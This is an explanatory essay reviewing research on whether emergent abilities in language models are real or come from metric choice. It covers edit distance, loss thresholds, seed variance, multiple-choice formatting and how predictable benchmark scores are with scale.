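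They first scored the answers by exact match and found the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. Then they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's answer into the correct one. The models improved gradually with size on this metric. Edit distance also grew roughly in proportion to answer length, as L(1 − p) predicts.

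A second experiment kept exact match as the metric but used more questions. All four models, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This experiment is the more persuasive of the two because it doesn't change what counts as a right answer.

Both experiments used only four models. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, and the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues had located the jump, was not included. The claim that GPT-3 improved smoothly over that range is therefore based only on the models at either end of it. Berti and colleagues add that some of the published curves are visibly irregular, and that the paper claims only a "qualitative" match with the formula, without error bounds or a statistical test.

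### Which metrics show jumps

Arithmetic is only one task, so Schaeffer and colleagues also checked which metrics show jumps across BIG-Bench. Jumps should appear under any reasonable metric if they come from the models, but mostly under a few harsh ones if they come from the scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured suddenness with a score that the makers of BIG-Bench devised. It divides the difference between the best and worst results in a model family by the median change in result between neighbouring model sizes. The score is low when a family improves in equal steps and high when it stays flat and then jumps. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's first author, had compiled by hand. Those cases involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92%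 of them used either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

LaMDA's outputs were public, so they could also score them with a different metric. They chose tasks that showed a jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, this test covered three tasks, one of which had shown no jump under the original metric.

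The number of metrics that count as emergent depends on the threshold. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, where the score is the total gain divided by the median step between models. Berti and colleagues would also count scores between 20 and 100 as emergent. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

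The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nine in ten tasks did, about nine in ten jumps would appear under them even if the metric had no influence. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so a real jump could also have appeared under the others. They also point out that jumps have many chances to appear by accident. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million). If noise alone made one in a thousand look like a jump, there would be 88 false cases.

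### Making jumps on purpose

The third test reverses the procedure. Researchers had not reported sudden leaps in models that process images, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create some by choosing a strict metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. As the networks grew, the average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. But when the researchers defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly for some cutoffs. They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but it jumped when the transformers got credit only for classifying a whole sequence correctly. The researchers found the same pattern when a convolutional network, an older design for processing images,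 classified handwritten digits.

These experiments show that a strict metric can produce a sudden jump in scores even when the system improves gradually. Establishing that this happened in a particular language model requires evidence from that model's own answers.

### The claims in the paper and in the press

Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious in the published paper than in its title. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their message concerns only some of the abilities others had claimed. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because outsiders had no access to them. They acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and that human judgement might have a threshold too. They also discuss a rival explanation, in which the scaling curve does bend at certain model sizes, and accept that each explanation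 may be right for different abilities.

Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute. He said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. He also said of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that conclusion, because they rescored existing models and did not forecast how a new model would perform.

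### A sum with one wrong digit is wrong

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) argues for partial credit using the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Jason Wei had already rejected this kind of reasoning in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37, and that any rule for giving 37 some credit would be arbitrary. He adds that because researchers work to raise benchmark scores, benchmarks should reward what people want.

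For a user this is surely right, so the leap in usefulness was real. A calculator that is wrong 92% of the time is worthless, while one that is wrong 20% of the time gives answers that are at least worth checking. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post on the dispute, compares this to an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty within a short time. Both measurements are correct, but many real tasks are like the hurdle, because one bad step in a chain of reasoning can make the final answer wrong.

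A forecaster also needs a metric to give early signs of what the next model will do. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict exact match, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that smooth metrics leave the sudden rise in exact match unexplained. The objection works against edit distance alone, but it is weaker against the formula, because p^L gives the expected exact match for any value of p.

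Some of the disagreement is about the word "emergent". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that changing the metric cannot undo a model's acquisition of an ability, and that a steep curve is a poor test of emergence. If developers had trained only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, but the large models would have the same abilities. Berti and colleagues also think that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would rather look inside the model for a compact mechanism that explains the ability, a test that researchers have applied to only a handful of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

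### What edit distance rewards

Even people who accept partial credit may doubt that edit distance gives it for the right things. Berti and colleagues use the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but edit distance treats this as a near miss because only one digit is wrong. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) scored arithmetic by exact match, edit similarity (edit distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and relative error (the size of the mistake as a share of the correct answer). The table applies all three, counting each digit as one token.

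| Correct answer | Model's answer | Exact match | Edit distance | Edit similarity | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | 9723 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.01% |
| 9724 | 2724 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 72% |
| 9724 | 972 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 1000 | 999 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.1% |

Edit distance gives the first three answers the same score and the last one the worst score, although it is off by only 1. Relative error is also biased because it depends mostly on the leading digits. Neither metric measures whether the model has carried out the addition.

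A model can also improve its edit distance in ways that have little to do with adding. If it answers with random digits but always gives the right number of them, about a tenth will be correct. When the sum of two four-digit numbers has five digits, the first is always 1, so a model can learn that digit without adding. Some of the smooth improvement in small models may therefore come from learning what an answer looks like.

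The argument can still hold despite these criticisms, because it needs edit distance only as a stand-in for the average probability of a correct token, not as a good measure of arithmetic. The experiment with larger test sets avoids the dispute, since it uses exact match throughout. Berti and colleagues object to that experiment too. It plots accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look small, and they see no "evaporation" of the ability in such a curve. They are right that the gain is large, but the logarithmic axis shows that accuracy was already multiplying from one small model to the next when it was still too low to see on an ordinary axis.

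### Errors that come together

The formula p^L assumes that a mistake in one token doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is untrue but use it as an approximation. It fails in arithmetic because one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong.

Dependence of this kind weakens the effect. Suppose again that p is 0.5 and the answer has five tokens. If errors were independent, about 3% of answers would be right. If the tokens were always all right or all wrong, 50% of answers would be right, and accuracy would rise as smoothly as p. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

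*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) measured how accuracy depends on task length in three recent models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Raju and Netrapalli used about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, adding long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They report that a formula that assumes independent errors, such as p^L, fits such data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens accumulate over the task, and that the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two constants, a noise rate r and a number q of plausible directions in which the model can go wrong. Under this formula, accuracy stays close to 1 on short tasks and then declines as a power of the length, which is slower than the exponential decline of p^L. The formula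 fitted most of the tasks well, but showed regular deviations on some and failed completely on one.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. With a 1% error rate on every token, a text of 100 tokens would be error-free only 37% of the time, and much longer texts almost never. The paper argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. In that case, the exponent in the formula should be closer to the number of key tokens than to L.

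A steady fall in the noise rate still produces a sudden rise in the score under either alternative. For q = 2, the formula of Raju and Netrapalli simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(r × length²)), where r is the noise rate. On a task with a length of 100, a model gets 1% right when r is 0.01, 10% when r is 0.001, 63% when r is 0.0001 and almost 100% when r is 0.00001. So the independence assumption affects how steep the curve is and where it turns, which matters for a forecast, but the general argument doesn't depend on it.

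### Smooth afterwards, predictable beforehand

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable even if the metric explains the jumps, because the paper gives no way to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. The post *Emergent abilities and grokking* adds that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simple steps until someone has solved it, so even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which new tasks the model will solve. Wei notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while some abilities cannot be predicted even from models with half the compute.

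The accuracies for three-digit addition allow a rough check. The GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 1% and 8%. If the loss follows a power law, those two results give an exponent of about 0.9, and extending the curve to 175 billion parameters gives an accuracy of 79%. The actual figure was 80%. The close agreement is partly luck, since rounding in the 1% and 8% alone would allow any forecast from 68% to 88%. Two points also determine the curve completely, so they can't be used to test it. Still, the formula would have roughly predicted the jump from 8% to 80%.

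The same curve implies that the 2.7-billion-parameter model answers about one question in 36,000 correctly. It would score zero on an ordinary test, so a forecaster whose largest model was this size would have had no trend to extend. Whether the jump was predictable therefore depended on how precisely anyone had measured the small models.

Hu and colleagues built a method for measuring such low success rates. They let a model try each question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, up to about 100,000 times, instead of adding more questions. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the model's chance of solving that question. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that success rates of around 1 in 100,000 rose steadily with size. They then fitted a curve of the form exp(−c/N^α), which is p^L with the length included in c. They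 fitted each question separately, because success rates on easy questions approach 100% while those on hard ones are still near zero, and used the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that the small models almost never solved. Finally, they predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

| Task | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
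| Writing short programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emojis, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

These are forecasts of exact success, with no partial credit, and they are good evidence that scores near zero can contain a usable trend. But they extrapolate only a short way, to a model 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit. All of that model's scores were still on the low, flat part of the curve, so the method had not yet predicted a sudden gain. It also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small gains.

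Sudden gains can look gradual when more models are plotted, as well as when models get more attempts. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that several of the jumps reported by Wei and colleagues become smooth S-shaped curves with many more models in the plot, and that results from weak models often predicted where the rise would come. Wei's answer to such arguments is that developers don't train models at such fine intervals. Below some size the scores are flat, and extending a flat line doesn't predict a rise. That answer still holds for exact-match scores from ordinary test sets.

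### Jumps that partial credit leaves in place

The formula assumes that the loss falls smoothly, which may not be true on some tasks. Wei and colleagues took three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers and scored them with every metric the benchmark offers, including several that give partial credit. The scores jumped at the same model size under every metric. Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic, naming chemical elements, translating from French and transcribing from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks with such jumps.

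Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial reply, because a metric can give partial credit and still be harsh. BLEU, a common score for translations, multiplies the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. A perfect three-word translation contains no four-word sequence, so it can score zero. In simulations, BLEU and a similar metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, changed sharply when the error rate per token changed only a little. A jump under these metrics is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

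The reply does not cover phonetic transcription. Wei points out that the loss on this task breaks with its earlier trend at about the model size where the score begins to rise sharply. If the probability of the correct token rises abruptly, the metric can't be the whole cause. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made the same point more generally to Quanta Magazine, saying that jumps also occur on tasks with a single step and under continuous metrics, so the metric cannot explain all of them.

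Hu and colleagues found a different kind of exception with their repeated attempts. They tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success accelerated as the models grew, more than the curve that had worked elsewhere allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the growth was unclear.

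They also proved that multiplying the success rates of several steps cannot produce this acceleration. If each step follows the standard curve, the steps that improve fastest soon stop causing failures and the slowest step then limits overall success, so progress slows relative to the curve. They suggest instead that a model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that a better one takes over once the model is large enough. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the data, but they call their test superficial, and each task had only 20 questions. Berti and colleagues review further experiments in which scores rise sharply under continuous metrics. In some, the rise occurs when the pretraining loss passes a threshold, while in others it occurs only with some random seeds.

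## Jumps that remain when the metric is smooth

Two research groups scored models with a continuous metric on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting, and still found a jump rather than a slope. This suggests that strict scoring doesn't cause every jump. One group attributed the jump to the pretraining loss falling below a certain value, and the other to chance differences between training runs. A simpler explanation than either may be that small models have learned some of the answers but not how to reply with a letter.

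### Scores plotted against loss

Researchers usually plot benchmark scores against model size or compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted them against pretraining loss. They argue that loss is a better measure of how much a model has learned, since the same compute can produce very different losses.

The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested each one about every 43 billion tokens. All three used the same text, tokenizer and basic design, so their losses were comparable. On each of twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. When they plotted scores against compute instead, the three models followed different curves on most benchmarks.

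On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, the maths benchmark GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. None of them used more than 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the rule C ≈ 6ND. Their scores rose as loss fell on the eight easier benchmarks and stayed close to chance on the other four. A forecaster with only these models would have seen steady progress on trivia and no sign that MMLU scores were about to rise.

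"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tested whether the metric caused the jumps by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct choice stayed flat, then rose at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before that point, but a model can improve it without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models reached that only after their loss had fallen below the threshold.

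Du and colleagues raise the same objection about the BIG-Bench tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear. They estimate that only the largest model scored better on those tasks than a model that gives every option equal probability. This estimate depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled the score. If the guess is right, the smaller models improved smoothly mostly because they spread probability more evenly over the options.

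### What a threshold in loss means

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size that depends on the training data. Suppose that, for a given amount of text, the loss is 1.9 + 0.5/N^0.34, with N in billions of parameters. A model then needs 4.5 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2. If more text lowers the first term to 1.8, 1.9 billion parameters are enough. This would explain how Meta's LLaMA-13B, which was trained on more and better-filtered text than GPT-3, could beat it on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters.

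MMLU scores climb gradually rather than jump once loss falls below the threshold of 2.2. A forecaster could therefore extend the trend once it has begun, but couldn't tell from earlier scores when it would begin. The 2.2 threshold applies only to models with the same tokenizer and training text. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at lower losses are not guaranteed.

A threshold in pretraining loss does not explain why an ability appears. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and many abilities improve together as it falls. If models trained on the same text learn abilities in roughly the same order, each ability will appear at about the same loss in all of them, whatever causes it.

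Evidence from other models is limited. The scores of Meta's LLaMA models and of Pythia, a set of open research models, also depend on loss rather than size, apart from some early results for the largest LLaMA. But even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so it can't show a threshold on those benchmarks. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes acquired several abilities on an artificial recall task at about the same loss, except that a "tiny" model gained one of them at a loss about 0.02 higher than the other models did.

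These results refute the claim that all jumps come from the metric. The probability of the correct choice is about as direct a continuous metric as a multiple-choice test allows, and it began to improve at the same point as accuracy. The evidence from GSM8K is weaker because answers were scored by exact match, which could still account for the flat part of the curve.

### One training run per size

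Most scaling plots show a single training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of each size 250 times on a counting task and 200 times on addition, changing only the random seed. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer backwards and had hints marking which digits belonged together, a format in which transformers can learn a method that works on longer numbers.

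At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups. One group failed on almost all the longer sums, and the other got a substantial share of them right. As the models grew, more of the runs fell into the second group.

To see how this produces a jump, suppose that every run scores either about 0 or about 90, and that the chance of scoring about 90 rises steadily from 20% to 80% over five model sizes.

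| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most common score | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35% | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 45 | 0 or 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 65% | 59 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 80% | 72 | 90 | 90 |

The average rises by about 14 points at each step, but no single run scores 45. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 42% chance of seeing exactly one leap from 0 to 90, as in the last column, and a 55% chance of seeing the score fall back to 0 at some larger size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why some BIG-Bench scores go up and down as models grow.

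In their addition results, too, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. In the counting task, they could pick out one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. Neither seed was special, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

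Some changes were abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No addition model with fewer than three layers did well on the longer sums, but a group of three-layer models did. One-layer counting models were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on but failed on long sequences, regardless of width. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a task has a minimum model size, but that this size can be well below the one at which most runs succeed. A researcher with one run per size will therefore tend to overestimate the minimum.

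The chance that a run succeeds doesn't always rise with model size. When the counting models became wider at a fixed depth, their average accuracy fell before it rose again. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came entirely from a smaller share of runs succeeding.

Forecasters would need many training runs to measure that chance precisely. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 200 runs the error is still 3.5 points, and nobody can train a very large model that many times.

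### Two groups under a continuous loss

Exact match could create the two groups, because a model that gets one digit wrong in every sum scores zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a continuous error measure. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged across sums. An average over the tokens would hide a single bad digit among 40 good ones. The addition runs still formed two groups. In the counting task, the failing runs were more spread out but still formed a separate bump.

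They then looked for the same effect in larger language models. Training these from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they started from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

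When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. Every run of the larger model reached that level with a share of only 10%.

The split remained when they measured the loss on the correct answers. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, p was below 0.001, meaning that fewer than one in a thousand samples from a single-peaked distribution would show a gap that large. The weakest runs also fell into groups when measured by loss, which could not be seen in their accuracy because they all scored about zero.

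The distribution of training loss across the runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities. They had too few runs of each kind to see differences between seeds, and those differences may matter more than the loss close to a threshold.

The MMLU experiment only loosely imitates scaling. Both models are small, and all 80 runs kept most of what the original model had learned, so their results may vary more or less than those of 80 complete training runs would. The researchers mainly varied the share of MMLU questions rather than model size. When they compared sizes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had five passes over the data and the smaller one had only two, which could account for part of the larger model's advantage. Some distributions for the larger model come from only 20 runs per mixture.

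Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided the problem of partial retraining by studying Pythia models fully pretrained with ten different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers ending in 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but when they learned it varied by seed.

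In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. They traced the change to the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version after the jump into the version before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

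The overall loss can still be smooth despite such jumps if it averages over many skills that appear at different times. But Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether the same holds for harder skills and larger models.

In this work, the difference between failing and successful runs is real and does not come from the metric. But the sharp threshold in model size on a typical scaling plot can still be an artefact, because the plot shows one run for each size instead of a distribution of runs.

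### Learning to answer with a letter

MMLU questions list four options, and the model has to reply with A, B, C or D. It therefore needs to know the right answer and match it to its letter. The runs by Zhao and colleagues that scored near 0% did worse than guessing because they failed to produce valid letters at all. The researchers point out that these runs differed from the higher-scoring ones mostly in how they handled the format.

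Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) separated the two skills in three Chinchilla-family models by scoring each model once on the letter of the right answer and once on its text.

| Parameters | MMLU accuracy by letter | MMLU accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model had some of the knowledge but could not pick the letter of the correct answer. On an artificial multiple-choice test that needed no knowledge, only the largest model did better than chance. Lieberum and colleagues think this skill probably appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because it is hard to learn. The multiple-choice format can't explain the whole jump, because accuracy also more than doubled between the middle and largest models when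 answers were scored by their text.

Models can quickly learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that state that corn is yellow, ask what colour corn is, and list four colours, so the model only has to give the letter next to "yellow". Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from near chance to almost 100% on such questions between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Some versions that had mastered the format still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

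*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the most direct test of the format explanation. The researchers evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. MMLU scores still rose sharply under the Brier score, as Du and colleagues had found. Scores rose more smoothly, even in plain accuracy, when the researchers left out the lettered list and took the answer text to which the model gave the highest probability. They also rewrote ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by answer text, as lettered questions, and jumps appeared that the Brier score did not remove.

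They also trained the older models, those from before November 2023, further on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Without this extra training, MMLU scores rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is consistent with the 28 smaller runs of Du and colleagues, which all used less compute than that and scored close to chance. After training on 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a twentieth as much compute. A straight line in the logarithm of compute then accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The extra training may have taught the models some facts as well as the format, so the comparison between letters and answer text is cleaner evidence.

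The format explanation partly supports the metric argument, since the jump in MMLU scores does come largely from how researchers test the models. But changing the metric doesn't remove the jump, because every metric computed on the answer letters depends on the same missing skill. To remove it, a forecaster has to change the task, either by scoring the answer text or by training all the models on the format first.

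Two findings of Du and colleagues don't fit this explanation easily. The first is that GSM8K scores began to rise at the same loss as MMLU scores, even though GSM8K has no lettered options. A broader version of the explanation might cover this, since practice on maths problems also made GSM8K scores rise in smaller models. The second is that scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice prompts much like those of MMLU. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer while MMLU requires outside knowledge. If their models answered RACE by letter, they had learned the format well before their MMLU scores began to rise, and something else kept those scores low. Rescoring the same models on the text of the MMLU answers would show whether their knowledge also began to grow only at a loss of 2.2.

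## Why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A model's loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question usually falls steadily with training compute, but its accuracy often doesn't rise steadily, because accuracy also depends on the wrong choices. If a wrong choice gains probability faster than the right answer, the model can get the question wrong even though its loss has improved. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this weakens the link between scores and compute.

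### From likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of open models: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. Within a family, compute varies because the models differ in size or because the developers saved copies of one model during training. Cerebras-GPT has seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, while LLM360 supplied 13 saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers tested the models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and kept the score for every question instead of only the benchmark average.

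The calculation of a score has four steps:

1. Take the log-likelihood of each choice, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would continue the question with that choice. For the right answer, this is the loss with its sign reversed.
2. Undo the logarithm to get each choice's probability, out of everything the model could have written.
3. Divide the right answer's probability by the total for all the choices on offer. The result is its share.
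4. Turn the shares into a metric. Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the shares and a perfect answer, which would give 1 to the right choice and 0 to the others.

An invented question with four choices shows how the steps can disagree.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
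| Probability of the strongest wrong choice | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right answer's share | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The right answer has become twice as likely, so the loss has improved. But the strongest wrong choice has become more than three times as likely, so the right answer's share of the probability among the choices has fallen, and the model now gets the question wrong. Anyone who looked only at the right answer's probability would have expected the model to do better on this question.

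### The drop on ARC Challenge

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute across the models in each family. Their main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in compute brings a higher score and about 0 if the two are unrelated. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. Using the probability instead of its logarithm gave the same correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. When the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the available choices, only about 40% of the questions were above 0.75. The Brier score followed compute about as poorly as this share did, and accuracy followed it even less closely.

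Much of the predictability is therefore lost before answers are marked right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the ordering (log-likelihood and probability highest, then share, Brier score and accuracy) for each benchmark and model family, using four ways of summarising the correlations, such as the mean and the median. The ordering held in at least 85.6% of cases with Spearman correlations and 90.4% with Kendall correlations, both of which compare ranks, and in at least 82.4% with Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line.

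The further drop at the accuracy step is partly due to ties in the rank correlation. Suppose that the six smallest of seven models get a question wrong and the largest gets it right. Accuracy never falls as compute increases, but the rank correlation between them is only 0.61 because six of the scores are tied. The share has no such ties, so they can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%.

Schaeffer and colleagues had the scores of all the models and did not try to predict the larger models' scores from those of the smaller ones, so their correlations also don't show how well such a forecast would work.

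### Why a continuous metric does not repair this

The right answer's share of the choices' total probability and the Brier score are both continuous, but both depend on the wrong choices. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the right answer's share against its original probability, almost any value of one could occur with almost any value of the other. The Brier score is calculated from the shares, so it cannot recover the original probability. It also depends on how the remainder is split among the wrong choices. If the right answer has a share of 0.40 and three wrong choices have 0.20 each, the Brier score is 0.48 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong choice has all of the remaining 0.60, the score is 0.72 and the model answers incorrectly.

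A metric can change gradually and still be only loosely related to compute, which qualifies the 2023 paper's use of the Brier score to remove jumps. The 2023 formula for arithmetic avoided this problem because it applied to answers the model writes out and used only the probability of the correct tokens. On multiple-choice tests, the metrics most closely related to compute leave out the wrong choices, and so they also leave out the comparison that decides whether the model gets the question right.

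Schaeffer and colleagues add that using more questions doesn't solve the problem, because changes in the wrong choices do not "average out". This is true of a general shift towards wrong choices, which lowers accuracy however many questions there are. But chance flips on separate questions largely cancel in a benchmark of several thousand, so total accuracy can be predictable even when results on individual questions are erratic.

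Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU. One question was about where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP assigned an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct answer. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out in the smaller models, which could explain why the overall MMLU score stayed flat before it rose.

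### Modelling the wrong choices

Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a scaling trend to the probability of every wrong choice on every question, then calculating accuracy from all the predicted probabilities. They found it somewhat encouraging that the probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong choices varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

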